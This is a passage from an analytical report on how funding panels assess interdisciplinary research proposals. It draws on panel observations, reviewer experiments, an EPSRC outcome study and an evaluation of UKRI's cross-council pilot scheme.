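Deference could therefore hurt proposals that need approval from more than one specialist. Suppose a panel has one expert per field, and each expert finds a fatal objection to 30% of the proposals they assess. A single-field proposal then has a 70% chance of surviving. A two-field proposal has to survive both experts, so its chance is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, if their objections are independent. The gap would be smaller on a disciplinary panel, where a single-field proposal also faces several experts.

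Specialists' severity towards their own field seems to contradict cognitive particularism, the tendency to favour one's own kind of work. Part of the explanation may be that a field includes many kinds of work. A quantitative sociologist can be severe about most of sociology, including much of the quantitative part, and still think the proposal with the cleverest regression is the best.

Lamont and colleagues found that panellists who were tough on their own disciplines were also influenced by personal taste when they lacked technical knowledge. A keen follower of modern dance liked a proposal on dance, and an anthropologist who had just been observing songbirds supported one on songbirds. A historian who did comparative work openly favoured comparative proposals.

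How severely panelists judged proposals from their own discipline also depended on how many awards it won. Historians won many and could be hard on other historians without fearing that history would get none. Philosophy won few, and colleagues described the two philosophers as very eager to see it represented. A panel's only philosopher might therefore help a project that is half philosophy, or might prefer to save the panel's goodwill for one that is wholly philosophy. The interviews don't show which is more likely.

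### Lost credit for integration

Oxley and colleagues report that individual reviewers mostly assessed the excellence of the disciplinary elements they knew, and gave little credit for a project's potential as a whole. Even when reviewers approve of both halves of a project, they may give no marks for how the halves fit together, which is the reason for proposing them as one project.

The order in which panellists ask questions can have the same effect. A China specialist in the American study wanted specialists to endorse a proposal first, and only then would ask whether it offered anything to anyone else. Under that rule, integration can help a proposal that has already satisfied specialists in its home discipline, but it can't make up for a weakness there.

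A separate criterion for interdisciplinarity might help. A NordForsk panellist said that without one, the scientific experts would have praised a good project and not cared whether it was truly interdisciplinary. In this case, the criterion protected integrated projects from strong competitors that were interdisciplinary in name only. Oxley and Gulbrandsen (2025), in *Variability and negligence*, similarly found that panels gave societal impact little weight unless it had its own criterion with a clearly assigned weight and the panel scored it together in a highly structured discussion.

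But listing interdisciplinarity as a criterion on the form doesn't guarantee that panels judge it separately. In another NordForsk meeting, a panellist who had given a proposal 6 for interdisciplinarity offered to lower it to 4 because the proposal was messy and hard to understand. The panel agreed, then settled on 4 for scientific quality and 4 overall, so the same confusion counted against the proposal in all three scores. The panel may well have been right that the proposal was badly written, but the interdisciplinarity score was no longer a good measure of how interdisciplinary it was.

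### How averaging turns doubts into a rejection

The panel or the funder must finally combine several opinions into one number. A FRIPRO panellist told Oxley that reviewers would often say a proposal was outside their area and invite the others to disregard their mark. Even so, the easiest course was to take some kind of average of all the marks.

The invented scores below use a five-point scale and a funding line of 4.4.

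| Situation | Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers like the proposal | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.50 | Funded |
| Two are enthusiastic, one is not | 5, 5, 3 | 4.33 | Rejected |
| All three are slightly cautious | 4.5, 4.5, 4 | 4.33 | Rejected |
| The sceptic moves up half a point | 5, 5, 3.5 | 4.50 | Funded |
| The enthusiasts move down half a point each | 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 4.00 | Rejected |

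In the second row, two of the three reviewers gave the proposal a 5, the highest possible mark, but it still lost to one that received no 5s. This may be the right result if the third reviewer gave it a 3 because the statistics were wrong. But if that reviewer chose 3 because they couldn't judge the proposal, it should have ranked near the top, since both other marks were 5. The average is the same either way, so it doesn't show which reason applied.

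Oxley and Gulbrandsen call disagreement productive when it comes from different scholarly judgements, and unproductive when reviewers interpret the criteria or the scale differently, or try to game the system. A panel can only tell the two apart by asking reviewers why they gave their marks. In one FRIPRO meeting, the moderator asked an expert why they had given a 6 to a proposal they had criticised. The expert replied that they always scored one point above everyone else.

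Split scores are probably not the main problem, though, since Seeber and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about interdisciplinary proposals than about others. The proposal in the third row of the table also scores 4.33, but its reviewers almost agree. Three slightly low scores can keep a proposal from being funded just as one very low score can, and an analysis of disagreement alone would miss this.

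This kind of caution should also lower average scores, but the COST study found no such effect. COST matched reviewers to research areas, so they may have had less reason to be cautious. Or the reviewer who described holding back may have been unusual. Experiments that give the same proposal to reviewers with different expertise could test this better than interviews can.

### What discussion could change

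In principle, a panel meeting can remedy partial assessments by letting members combine what each of them knows. Discussion can also correct misunderstandings, which no formula for combining written scores could do. One FRIPRO panellist had given a 4 because of a misunderstanding, realised this during the discussion and offered to raise the score to 6.

In the NordForsk panel with the hostile outside reviews, discussion also helped an interdisciplinary proposal. Out of respect for the very negative reviews, one panellist suggested a score of 5. A colleague proposed a 7, arguing that the reviewers had judged the project from a disciplinary perspective. The panel settled on slightly more than 6. Without the meeting, the outside reviews would probably have decided the outcome.

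In one FRIPRO panel, a highly interdisciplinary proposal related to COVID received scores from 4 to 6. One social scientist had given it 4 on every criterion, mainly because COVID research had plenty of money elsewhere and it seemed unreasonable for a social science panel to fund the proposal. After hearing this, a colleague who had given it 6 on every criterion came to see it as a science project in a social science "wrapper". The colleague thought the scores should reflect that and asked why the proposal had come to this panel at all.

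This exchange may be the clearest example of how a disciplinary panel can penalize interdisciplinary proposals. The first panellist's main objection was about whose budget should fund the proposal, yet it lowered scores that were supposed to measure quality. A science panel might have made the same objection and said the money should come from this panel's budget.

Oxley and colleagues explain such cases partly by anchoring, in which the first marks pull later judgements towards them, and by group polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. Both are plausible, but one exchange isn't enough evidence to distinguish them from ordinary persuasion. Doing so would require scores from before and after many meetings and an independent measure of the proposals' quality.

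The wider evidence on whether panels strengthen reviewers' habits is mixed. In her paper on conservatism, Oxley found that discussion tended to reinforce panellists' focus on faults and their avoidance of risk. Low success rates made the focus on faults worse, because panellists came to see their task as eliminating proposals. Instructions that reserved the top score for faultless proposals also made it worse. By contrast, *Mitigating Negativity in Science Funding* (2025), presented in the same conference session, reports that individual reviewers gave too much weight to negative information and that group deliberation reduced this.

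Panel composition probably explains some of the difference. In another FRIPRO meeting, one panellist defended the only highly interdisciplinary proposal in the batch, saying that panels like this one repeatedly failed to allow for the trade-off between breadth and depth. A colleague answered that the panel had to reach consensus and that, given its composition, the score could not go above 5. In the NordForsk case, the proposal had two defenders. One supporter can explain a project to the others, but it seems to take a second for the explanation to influence the panel's decision.

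Expecting a discussion can also improve reviews. Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, found that panellists who expected to defend their marks in front of colleagues worked through proposals more systematically, partly to protect their reputations. A Dam panellist described waking at four in the morning before a meeting and going through all the grades and notes again. By contrast, a FRIPRO panellist had just received an update on an application to another funder, presumably as an outside reviewer, and could not remember the application.

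Studies that compare scores before and after a meeting miss this benefit, because the extra care already affects the first set of scores. Wang's estimate that roughly one application in ten crosses the funding line during discussion may therefore understate the value of meetings. Careful reading should matter most for proposals that are hard to follow at first, as many interdisciplinary ones are. If American reviewers behave the same way, they could read less carefully when the National Science Foundation makes panel discussion optional, even for the proposals that panels still discuss.

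The benefit has limits, as one panellist admitted to reading a proposal much faster when not one of its two main reviewers, and to relying on whether the idea was appealing. Oxley and colleagues recommend active moderation, enough time for discussion and ways to hold both individuals and the panel accountable. For interdisciplinary proposals, they also recommend a separate criterion and panellists with varied expertise and experience of such research, and they see a need for separate competitions for the most radical projects. UKRI has gone further in one scheme by training assessors specifically for interdisciplinary work.

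Some funders have instead changed how reviewers work together. The Peer Circle, a German format that van den Besselaar and Mom (2026) describe in *Experimenting with Grant Peer Review*, lets members of a group openly assess only the parts they know. Laudel studied a procedure for networks of research groups. The procedure gave applicants a stronger role and forced reviewers to learn from each other's fields. It helped panels cope with interdisciplinary proposals, but she thought it would work only where such research was already common and the fields were not too far apart.

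## Whether reviewers are biased or the proposals are weaker

In the panels Oxley observed, some reviewers marked down interdisciplinary proposals for reasons that had little to do with quality, such as whose budget they should come from. But a proposal rejected for bad reasons may still have deserved rejection. Researchers have tried to separate bias from weakness by giving the same proposal to different reviewers and by checking how funded projects turned out. The most relevant results come from UK engineering, where teams that spanned more fields won grants less often, yet their funded projects showed no clear sign of doing worse. This suggests that reviewers were too hard on these teams, although the estimates are imprecise.

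### Four explanations for a lower success rate

Bammer suggested that unfair reviewing or weaker proposals could explain the Australian result. Higher risk in interdisciplinary proposals, or differences in where applicants choose to submit them, could also explain it.

Bammer's suspicion of reviewers comes partly from her own study of heroin prescription. Some of its most important questions belonged to no discipline, such as whether the treatment would attract users from elsewhere, a "honeypot effect" that the police feared. The disciplinary parts could look routine, since only the economists broke new ground in their own field. A demographer reviewing the proposal would have seen an ordinary population estimate and might have marked it as such, even though the whole study depended on it.

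She also holds applicants partly responsible. Disciplines enforce their own standards, but interdisciplinary researchers have yet to agree on what makes a proposal outstanding or poor. Until they do, it is hard to show whether a reviewer who calls an interdisciplinary proposal weak is right.

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, compare interdisciplinary research to products that mix categories, such as certain films and wines, which get lower ratings. The lower ratings can come partly from audiences, who doubt that anyone can do two things well, and partly from producers, who have less time for each and make a worse product. Researchers have to learn another field's methods and coordinate with people who work differently, but how much extra work this takes depends on the type of project. A single researcher who borrows a method from another field,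 for example, has nobody to coordinate with.

An interdisciplinary project can be well prepared and still be risky, because its two halves may not fit together. A reviewer who expects this may be right. Whether a low score is then a mistake depends on whether the funder wants reliable results or occasional breakthroughs.

Applicants' choices matter because a funder sees only the proposals it receives. Fontana, Iori and colleagues point out that researchers face conflicting incentives, since scientific advances and access to funding require interdisciplinary work but academic evaluation still follows traditional fields. Researchers who submit interdisciplinary proposals anyway may be unusually secure in their careers, or they may be trying a second panel after failing at their usual one.

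| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers undervalue sound proposals | Funded interdisciplinary projects do better than single-field projects with the same scores | They do no better, or do worse |
| Proposals are less well developed | Reviewers who know all the fields also score them lower | Such reviewers score them as highly as others |
| Proposals carry more risk | Funded projects include more failures and more great successes | Their results vary no more than those of other projects |
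| Applicants choose differently where to send them | The gap disappears when the same people's proposals to the same panel are compared | The gap remains in that comparison |

More than one explanation can be true. Interdisciplinary proposals could be slightly weaker on average, and reviewers could still mark them down by more than they deserve.

### Different reviewers for the same proposal

Nobody knows a proposal's true quality, but an experiment can avoid this problem by comparing the scores that different reviewers give the same proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, did this in a real competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related disease. The competition attracted 150 single-author proposals of about six pages each.

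The team recruited 142 of the school's leading researchers as reviewers. About a third had published on the disease, another third had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them. A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical subject headings, and the team compared these with the headings of each reviewer's papers to measure how close each proposal was to the reviewer's work.

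Reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was overall, reviewers whose work was most distant from a proposal scored it 0.86 points higher than those whose work was closest (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.5). That is about half the typical variation in scores that remains after removing differences between proposals and between reviewers. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores moved them an average of 32 places from their ranking by all reviewers' scores. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by an average of about 50 places.

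Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more in a proposal, and much of what they notice is faults. They found little sign of self-interest. Reviewers protecting their own research area should react most strongly to the very closest work, but scores rose steadily as proposals got further from the reviewer's expertise.

This finding is hard to reconcile with cognitive particularism, at least as a preference for familiar topics. If the pattern held across disciplines, a panel that knew only half of an interdisciplinary proposal would be too generous to it. However, all the reviewers were medical researchers, and Boudreau and colleagues liken the range of distances in their study to the range between subfields of one science. A heart specialist can follow a proposal about diabetes, but a chemist may not be able to follow one about ethics. The NordForsk reviewer who withheld the top mark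 because half of the project was unfamiliar was more like the chemist.

The experiment does support the concern that a proposal suffers when it has to satisfy a specialist from each field. A researcher surveyed for *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a study of interdisciplinary work in software engineering, described getting one reviewer from psychology and one from software engineering, so that "you can fulfill neither requirements completely".

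### Why novelty is not the same as crossing fields

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its subject-heading pairs that had never appeared in the medical literature. In a linear model of 689 scores, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. This simplifies the pattern, because a little novelty raised scores and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

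Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, but the proposals' novelty was not randomized. The team controlled for the author's publication record and for features of the text, such as its length and number of references, but could not rule out that very novel ideas are less promising on average.

The 2.67 points don't measure a penalty for interdisciplinary work, although readers sometimes take them that way, because novelty and interdisciplinarity are different properties. Health economics joins two distant disciplines, but thousands of papers have already done so, and a typical proposal would not be very novel. A proposal to link two hormones that nobody has studied together could be highly novel without leaving endocrinology. The result is still relevant to projects that combine fields for the first time.

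### Expert reviewers outside the experiment

Experts also seem to be harsher in ordinary reviewing. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications by reviewers who knew the applicants' names. Reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly gave worse scores. But reviewers were not assigned at random, and 90% of them placed themselves in or very near their general area of research, so the data include few outsiders.

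Gallo and colleagues contrast their result with Li's study of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, where applicants linked to panel members by citations were more likely to win funding. Panels knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications, so reviewers' familiarity with an applicant may have outweighed their severity towards the topic. Boudreau and colleagues report that Li also found panels judged these applicants' work more accurately. Reviewers can therefore be better informed about applicants they know and also biased in their favour.

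In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a 2026 survey of 52 published experiments in working peer review systems, Boudreau concludes that the choice of reviewers affects verdicts more reliably than checklists or other added procedures do. In one 2025 experiment, Rethlefsen and colleagues randomly assigned 400 review articles at three medical journals to normal review or to normal review plus an invited librarian with expertise in literature searches. Articles in the librarian group were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected at the first decision (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 23.8).

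This supports the worry that each additional kind of specialist brings more fatal objections. However, the librarian was added to the other reviewers, so any extra reviewer might have had a similar effect. The experiment also used finished articles, whose faults are easier to establish than those of a plan.

Other experiments focus on novelty and risk. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* examines how negative information affects reviewers of novel medical projects. Administrators chose the reviewers for their knowledge of the topic, so the study lacks the random variation in reviewers' distance from the projects. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered an experiment on whether a different way of scoring can reveal reviewers' aversion to risk. The usual overall score mixes a project's chance of success with its value if it succeeds. Scoring the two separately could show whether reviewers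 think interdisciplinary projects are less valuable or just less likely to succeed.

### Judging reviewers by later results

The outcome test compares the results of funded interdisciplinary projects with those of other funded projects. If reviewers hold interdisciplinary proposals to a higher standard, only the better ones are funded, so those projects should outperform the others. If the standard is the same and the proposals are weaker, the funded interdisciplinary projects should do no better and may do worse.

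The invented figures below show the logic and two ways it can fail. Single-field proposals have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the funder accepts those above 80. In the last column, citations are used as a proxy for value, as in most real studies.

| Invented group | Bar | Success rate | Average value of funded projects | Value shown by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-field | 80 | 20% | 90 | 90 |
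| Interdisciplinary, equally good, higher bar | 85 | 15% | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Interdisciplinary, values only up to 95, same bar | 80 | 16% | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Interdisciplinary, top 15% spread from 80 to 110, same bar | 80 | 15% | 95 | 95 |
| Interdisciplinary, equally good, higher bar, citations miss a tenth of the value | 85 | 15% | 92.5 | 83 |

The test works in the second and third rows, since funded interdisciplinary projects turn out better when reviewers are biased and worse when the proposals are weaker. In the fourth row, the test wrongly indicates bias. Reviewers apply the same standard to everyone, but the best interdisciplinary projects are exceptionally good and raise the average. In the last row, reviewers are biased, but citations don't show it.

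A more reliable test would compare interdisciplinary and single-discipline projects that only just won funding, because those projects barely met the reviewers' standard. This requires scores as well as outcomes, and there may be few interdisciplinary proposals near the funding cutoff.

### Diverse teams at the UK engineering council

Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, compared funding decisions with later results at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's main public funder in those fields. They studied 17,835 applications from 1996 to 2007, each with at least one engineer from one of 40 universities. EPSRC funded 34% of the applications.

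The study measured several kinds of diversity within teams, including the fields in which members had published, where they had earned their doctorates and how much their citation counts differed. Teams high on all three had a success rate of 28.3%, compared with 37.2% for teams low on all three. The two groups had similar past citations, academic rank and experience of applying, so weaker applicants are an unlikely explanation. But the comparison combines diversity of fields with differences in where members earned their doctorates and in their citation counts, which have little to do with interdisciplinarity.

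The gap was smaller for fields alone. With controls for the team's record, university and budget, each field that other members added to the team leader's lowered the chance of funding by about 1.7 percentage points near the average success rate. Leaders who divided their own publications evenly between fields also did worse. Publishing in many fields made no clear difference, so reviewers apparently didn't mind if a specialist occasionally published outside their main field.

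Banal-Estañol and colleagues then followed 1,453 projects funded from 2005 to 2007. They searched for papers published from 2008 to 2010 that acknowledged the grant, and counted a project as successful if its papers' citations put it in the top quarter of funded projects.

Rejected proposals have no results to count, so the researchers used changes in the council's funding rate to correct for the missing data. In quarters when the rate is high, the council funds some proposals that it would otherwise have rejected. If applicants don't time their submissions around the rate, researchers can use these extra winners in a statistical model to help estimate how rejected proposals would have performed. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether the correction was needed.

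Teams with more additional fields were more likely to succeed, but the estimate was 1.8 standard errors from zero. Of the five measures of diversity in knowledge and skills, this was the only one that was significant even at the 10% level. If the five measures were independent and unrelated to success, at least one would reach that level about 41% of the time. The estimate also fell to 0.6 standard errors from zero when the model included every kind of diversity.

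The evidence on education is stronger. Teams whose members had doctorates from more outside institutions won less often but were more likely to produce highly cited work (the estimate was 2.9 standard errors above zero). When the model included every kind of diversity, the number of institutions no longer helped, but teams with a larger share of members trained at other leading UK universities, or abroad but outside the US, still did better. The study's best evidence of bias therefore concerns outsiders to a university rather than people who cross fields.

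Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that the council was biased against diverse teams. By their definition, a funder is biased against a characteristic if that characteristic lowers the chance of funding but raises the chance of success. They call the evidence "weak" if only one of these effects is statistically significant. Even "weak" overstates the evidence when the effect on success is the one that isn't significant, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out slightly worse results. Still, their data make it hard to argue that teams with more fields were much worse.

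For teams led by a full professor, the penalty for each additional field was about 60% smaller. Reviewers may have been more confident that a mixed team would finish the work if a professor led it. Professors might also write better proposals for mixed teams. Their teams showed no clear difference in later success, but that comparison included only 428 funded projects, too few to settle the question.

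### How risk and slow citations affect the test

A project counted as successful only if it reached the top quarter, which favours risky work. Suppose interdisciplinary projects have the same average result as others but vary 30% more. If results follow a bell curve, about 30% of interdisciplinary projects will reach the level that 25% of the others reach. More of them will also fail badly, but a measure of top results doesn't count those failures. Reviewers who prefer steady results would then look biased, even though the average interdisciplinary project was no better than the ones they chose.

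Banal-Estañol and colleagues could not estimate how much results varied, but earlier work reviewed by Xiang and colleagues found that the citation impact of interdisciplinary papers is more variable, so the concern about uneven results is realistic. A funder that promises to support transformative research should arguably welcome this variation, while one that needs dependable results has a fair reason to avoid it.

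Citations that accumulate slowly create the opposite error. Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that the citation advantage of moderately interdisciplinary papers is larger in the long run. The UK study searched only three years of publications and found 963 papers for 1,493 funded projects. An interdisciplinary team that needed two years to learn to work together could have published its best paper after the period searched.

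Interdisciplinary work can also attract more citations for reasons unrelated to quality, since a paper relevant to two fields has more potential readers. Researchers therefore can't assume that citation counts always understate its value.

### Citation impact and productivity

Wider research on interdisciplinary work is also mixed. Xiang and colleagues summarise studies that link it to lower productivity and slower career progress, but also to higher citation impact when papers are moderately interdisciplinary or their authors come from different fields. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer citations per paper for UK investigators with grants from several councils.

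Lower productivity fits the idea that crossing fields makes research harder, but it doesn't show that the resulting proposals are worse, because a researcher may publish fewer papers of higher value. Higher citation impact doesn't prove quality either. Most of these studies include only published papers, so if journals hold interdisciplinary work to a higher standard, only the best of it gets into the data. The citation advantage would then reflect bias at journals rather than better research overall.

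Xiang and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 science and technology journals from 2018 to 2022. They measured interdisciplinarity by the diversity of topics in the title and abstract, and separately by the diversity of fields among the works cited. The two measures had a correlation of 0.56, but an increase of one standard deviation in topic diversity went with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of acceptance, while the same increase in reference diversity went with a 0.9 point higher chance.

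Manuscripts with wide-ranging topics did not do worse if their references were equally wide-ranging. Reviewers may distrust authors who claim to cover two fields but seem to know the literature of only one, which would be a reasonable judgement of quality rather than a prejudice. Alternatively, familiar references may reassure reviewers from each field, whatever the quality of the work.

Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary showed no penalty for either measure. This could mean their reviewers were fairer, but authors choose where to submit, so these journals may have received better or more suitable manuscripts. The associations are small, and judging finished papers is different from judging plans. Still, the opposite results for the two measures help explain why studies of proposals conflict. The Australian field codes are closer to a declaration of topic, the kind of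 interdisciplinarity that was associated with lower acceptance.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The best-supported explanation is that reviewers undervalue interdisciplinary proposals. Oxley's observations show how this can happen, and the UK results suggest that mixed teams were held to a higher standard. But the UK evidence is much stronger for teams with varied training than for teams with varied fields, and greater risk could produce a similar pattern. It is reasonable to believe that some reviewers undervalue these proposals, but not that this explains the whole Australian gap.

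The view that interdisciplinary proposals are generally much weaker has less support. The most diverse UK teams had records as good as those of the least diverse, and COST's matched reviewers scored interdisciplinary proposals about as highly as others. Smaller weaknesses remain plausible, especially in new teams, because good researchers can still write an unfocused proposal. The reviewer experiments can't settle this, since a distant reviewer's higher score may be fairer or less well informed.

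Risk probably explains part of the gap at funders that reward safe projects. The higher variation in citations supports this, but citations describe only published papers, and the relevant risk is that a project produces nothing worth publishing. Funders could measure that risk from final reports, including reports of failure.

The effect of applicants' choices is the hardest to judge because most studies cover one funder and don't follow people who apply elsewhere. These choices could widen the gap if rejected specialists apply in other fields, or hide it if researchers who expect unfair treatment submit only their best interdisciplinary ideas. Linking each researcher's applications across funders, including rejected ones, would show which happens more often.

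## Trials of review designed for interdisciplinary proposals

If reviewers undervalue interdisciplinary proposals, a funder can change who reviews them and how. UKRI put £65 million into a grant scheme with about 300 specially trained assessors. Canada has a standing committee for interdisciplinary proposals, and a group of Dutch panel members reassessed old proposals using explicit criteria. Most of the people involved liked the new methods, but nobody sent the same proposals through ordinary review for comparison. The trials therefore show that funders can run this kind of review, but not that it leads them to fund good projects that other panels would have rejected.

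### How the UK pilot worked

A UK researcher whose project spans several research councils normally has to apply to a lead council, which must cover at least 51% of the topic, so a project that divides evenly between two councils has no obvious lead. From 2023 to 2026, UKRI, which oversees the councils, tested an alternative called the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode pilot. ("Responsive mode" was UKRI's term for funding ideas that researchers propose themselves.) A central team ran the pilot, which gave grants of up to two years to projects costing between £200,000 and £1.2 million.

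*Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process and assesses the results. The consultancy Technopolis and a publicly funded research group wrote it with UKRI, so the funder helped to evaluate its own scheme.

UKRI required researchers from the different fields to design the project together, integrate their disciplines, and show "reciprocal benefits", meaning that each discipline would gain something and not just serve as a tool for another. A project that used existing machine learning software to sort medical scans would fail the last requirement unless machine learning researchers also learned something new from it.

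Applicants began with a short outline. UKRI staff checked that the topic crossed councils, with at least 10% of it belonging to a second one, and ruled out 77 of 979 outlines in the first round and 31 of 576 in the second. They then sent each remaining outline to a panel. UKRI had divided research into five broad domains:

- engineering and physical sciences
- earth, environmental and biological sciences
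- biomedicine and health
- arts and humanities
- social sciences

Five domains make ten pairs, and each pair had its own panel. A project in computing and economics, for instance, belonged with the panel for engineering and social science. UKRI split any panel that received too many outlines. If a project involved three domains, staff chose the panel with the most suitable members.

The assessors came from a new Interdisciplinary Assessment College. More than 1,300 people applied for its roughly 300 places, and UKRI selected members mainly for their experience of interdisciplinary research. They learned how to recognise integration in a proposal and how to reach agreement with colleagues from other fields. In the second round, they practised on real proposals from the first. Each proposal had three lead assessors. At the outline stage, UKRI picked them with the help of software that matched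 members' expertise to the proposal's topic.

Applicants with successful outlines then submitted full proposals. The three lead assessors for each proposal first discussed it on an online board and agreed on one joint set of questions for the applicant. In ordinary review, applicants may instead receive several separate reports that contradict each other. After the applicant had answered, the assessors entered their scores, and the whole panel met to discuss each proposal for 15 or 20 minutes.

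Finally, the panel sorted the proposals into five bands from A* to D, which allowed UKRI to compare proposals from strict and lenient panels. In the first round, UKRI could not fund every proposal in the top two bands, so it drew lots to choose 18 of 27 near-equal proposals in band A.

UKRI considered more than the panels' rankings. At the first outline stage it promoted 44 proposals from band B, a quarter of those it invited to continue, mostly to even out success rates between panels, and in some cases between regions and groups of applicants.

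### Who applied and who won

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines assessed | 899 | 535 |
| Full proposals assessed | 170 | 98 |
| Awards | 36 | 32 |
| Success rate at the full stage | 21% | 33% |
| Awards as a share of outlines assessed | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The success rate was higher in the second round because UKRI invited 100 full proposals instead of 175 and made almost as many awards. It also limited how many outlines each university could submit, so universities held their own competitions first. Researchers entered 1,060 applications in these, and only 3.0% of that number won a grant, so the chance of funding was low even with reviewers who understood interdisciplinary work.

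Of the 68 awards, 31 went to projects at the border of two scientific domains, 34 to projects that joined a science with the arts, humanities or social sciences, and three to projects between the arts and humanities and the social sciences. This last group made up only 103 of the 1,434 outlines. At the average success rate it would have won about five awards, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

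The entry rule probably explains part of the shortage. The two councils for the arts, humanities and social sciences cover 19 disciplines each, while the five science councils cover an average of seven. A project that joined music and literature could not apply because both fields belonged to one council, but a project that joined chemistry and atmospheric chemistry could, because those fields belonged to different councils. In the UK, as in Australia, whether a project crosses an administrative border is a poor measure of the distance between its fields.

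### Measuring interdisciplinarity from the text

To find out whether the pilot had funded interdisciplinary projects or just projects involving many disciplines, the evaluators developed a score called Signals of Interdisciplinary Focus in Text (SIFT). Two people marked 95 sentences from 19 of the pilot's full proposals as weak, medium or strong signs of interdisciplinarity. A program then searched the other proposals for similar sentences, gave each one points based on the examples it resembled, and adjusted the total for length.

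Funded proposals in the first round generally had higher SIFT scores than unfunded ones. But proposals in band B scored lower than those in bands C and D, which the panels had rated worse. Within band A, the winners of the draw scored higher on average than the losers, although the draw was random. These groups were small, so the differences between them should be interpreted cautiously.

The pilot's applications also scored much higher than a random sample of 576 projects that UKRI had previously funded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because UKRI had told the pilot's applicants to explain how they would integrate their disciplines, while most other applicants had no reason to write about it. The example sentences also came from the pilot, so the scoring favours the vocabulary that applicants learned from it.

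Scores rose sharply in the second round. Davé and colleagues attribute the rise largely to better guidance for applicants and a new, separate section for arguing that they fitted the scheme. They also acknowledge that a proposal can score well because it "says all the right things" without persuading an experienced assessor.

In a second comparison, the evaluators measured how widely each project spread across fields. They found the publications from the previous year that were most similar to the project, calculated each field's share of those publications, and summed the squares of the shares. This concentration index is 1 for a single field, 0.5 for an even split between two and 0.33 for an even split among three. One minus the index is the Rao-Stirling index with all fields treated as equally distant.

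| Projects | Number | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot awards, round one | 35 | 0.31 |
| Pilot awards, round two | 32 | 0.29 |
| Physics of Life (a programme joining physics and biology) | 25 | 0.30 |
| Global Challenges Research Fund | 1,018 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary cross-council arrangement | 51 | 0.44 |

The last row is the most relevant because those applicants went through the councils' normal system. Their projects resembled an even split between two fields, while the pilot's resembled an even split among three or slightly more. The pilot therefore gave UKRI a broader set of projects. But UKRI had asked for breadth and selected for it, so the figures don't show that ordinary panels had been rejecting broad proposals. Physics of Life produced projects just as broad by naming the fields it wanted.

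The evaluators also estimated novelty with a model trained on papers that led to Nobel prizes. Compared with benchmark projects on similar topics, the pilot's applications had 1.55 times the odds of being in the high-novelty group in the first round and 2.32 times the odds in the second. These results deserve little weight because the benchmark projects' average novelty score rose from 0.011 in the first comparison to 0.028 in the second, although their average spread of fields stayed the same.

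### Good integration and doubtful methods

In feedback on the second round's outlines, panels judged that 96 clearly fitted the scheme, with good integration, co-creation and reciprocal benefits. Of these, 58 went forward. Panels had expressed concerns about the proposed approach in 37 of the 38 that were rejected. No outline with a low fit went forward, and only about 11% of those with "some" fit did.

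These assessors had training in interdisciplinary research and had already approved of how the projects combined fields, so they probably didn't reject the proposals out of hostility. The result supports the view that some interdisciplinary proposals do have weak methods. It doesn't show that they are weaker than single-field proposals, because the pilot's panels didn't review any. A short outline also leaves little room to explain two methods.

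In the full stage of the second round, deputy chairs rated each proposal's interdisciplinarity as low, medium or high. Two-thirds of the proposals rated high overall won funding, twice the average rate. But the deputy chairs gave these ratings after the panel had scored the proposals, so their opinion of a proposal's general quality may have influenced the ratings. Five proposals rated high on every aspect were rejected, and three with no high ratings were funded.

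In both rounds, assessors with experience in both the sciences and the arts or social sciences gave lower scores than their colleagues. Davé and colleagues suggest that these assessors are harder to impress with claims about integration. Similarly, reviewers in the American medical experiment were harshest on work close to their own. Recruiting the most experienced interdisciplinary reviewers may therefore make scores better informed, but it is unlikely to raise them.

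### Confusion over the definition

Despite the training, the definition of interdisciplinary research confused applicants and assessors throughout the pilot. Some used "interdisciplinary" interchangeably with "multidisciplinary". Observers of second-round outline panels saw members spend much of their time discussing whether a proposal met the definition and whether another UKRI scheme could fund it. Most disagreements over scores came from different ideas of interdisciplinarity rather than disputes about a particular subject.

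Reciprocal benefits caused the most trouble. It is fairly easy to explain what a historian will contribute to a study of plant diseases, but harder to explain how the study will change history as a discipline. Assessors tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt if at least two disciplines could reasonably be expected to gain.

UKRI also changed how it scored interdisciplinarity. At the first outline stage, assessors gave it a separate mark, as Oxley and colleagues recommend. These marks varied more within several panels than the marks for novelty and timeliness did, and they didn't always match the written comments. Teams drawn from more organisations got higher marks, so assessors may have treated a varied team as proof of an integrated project. UKRI then switched to one overall score, and the link with team diversity disappeared. Some assessors worried that a single score could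 hide weak integration. The pilot suggests that a separate criterion helps only when reviewers already agree on what it means.

### Whether discussion improved decisions

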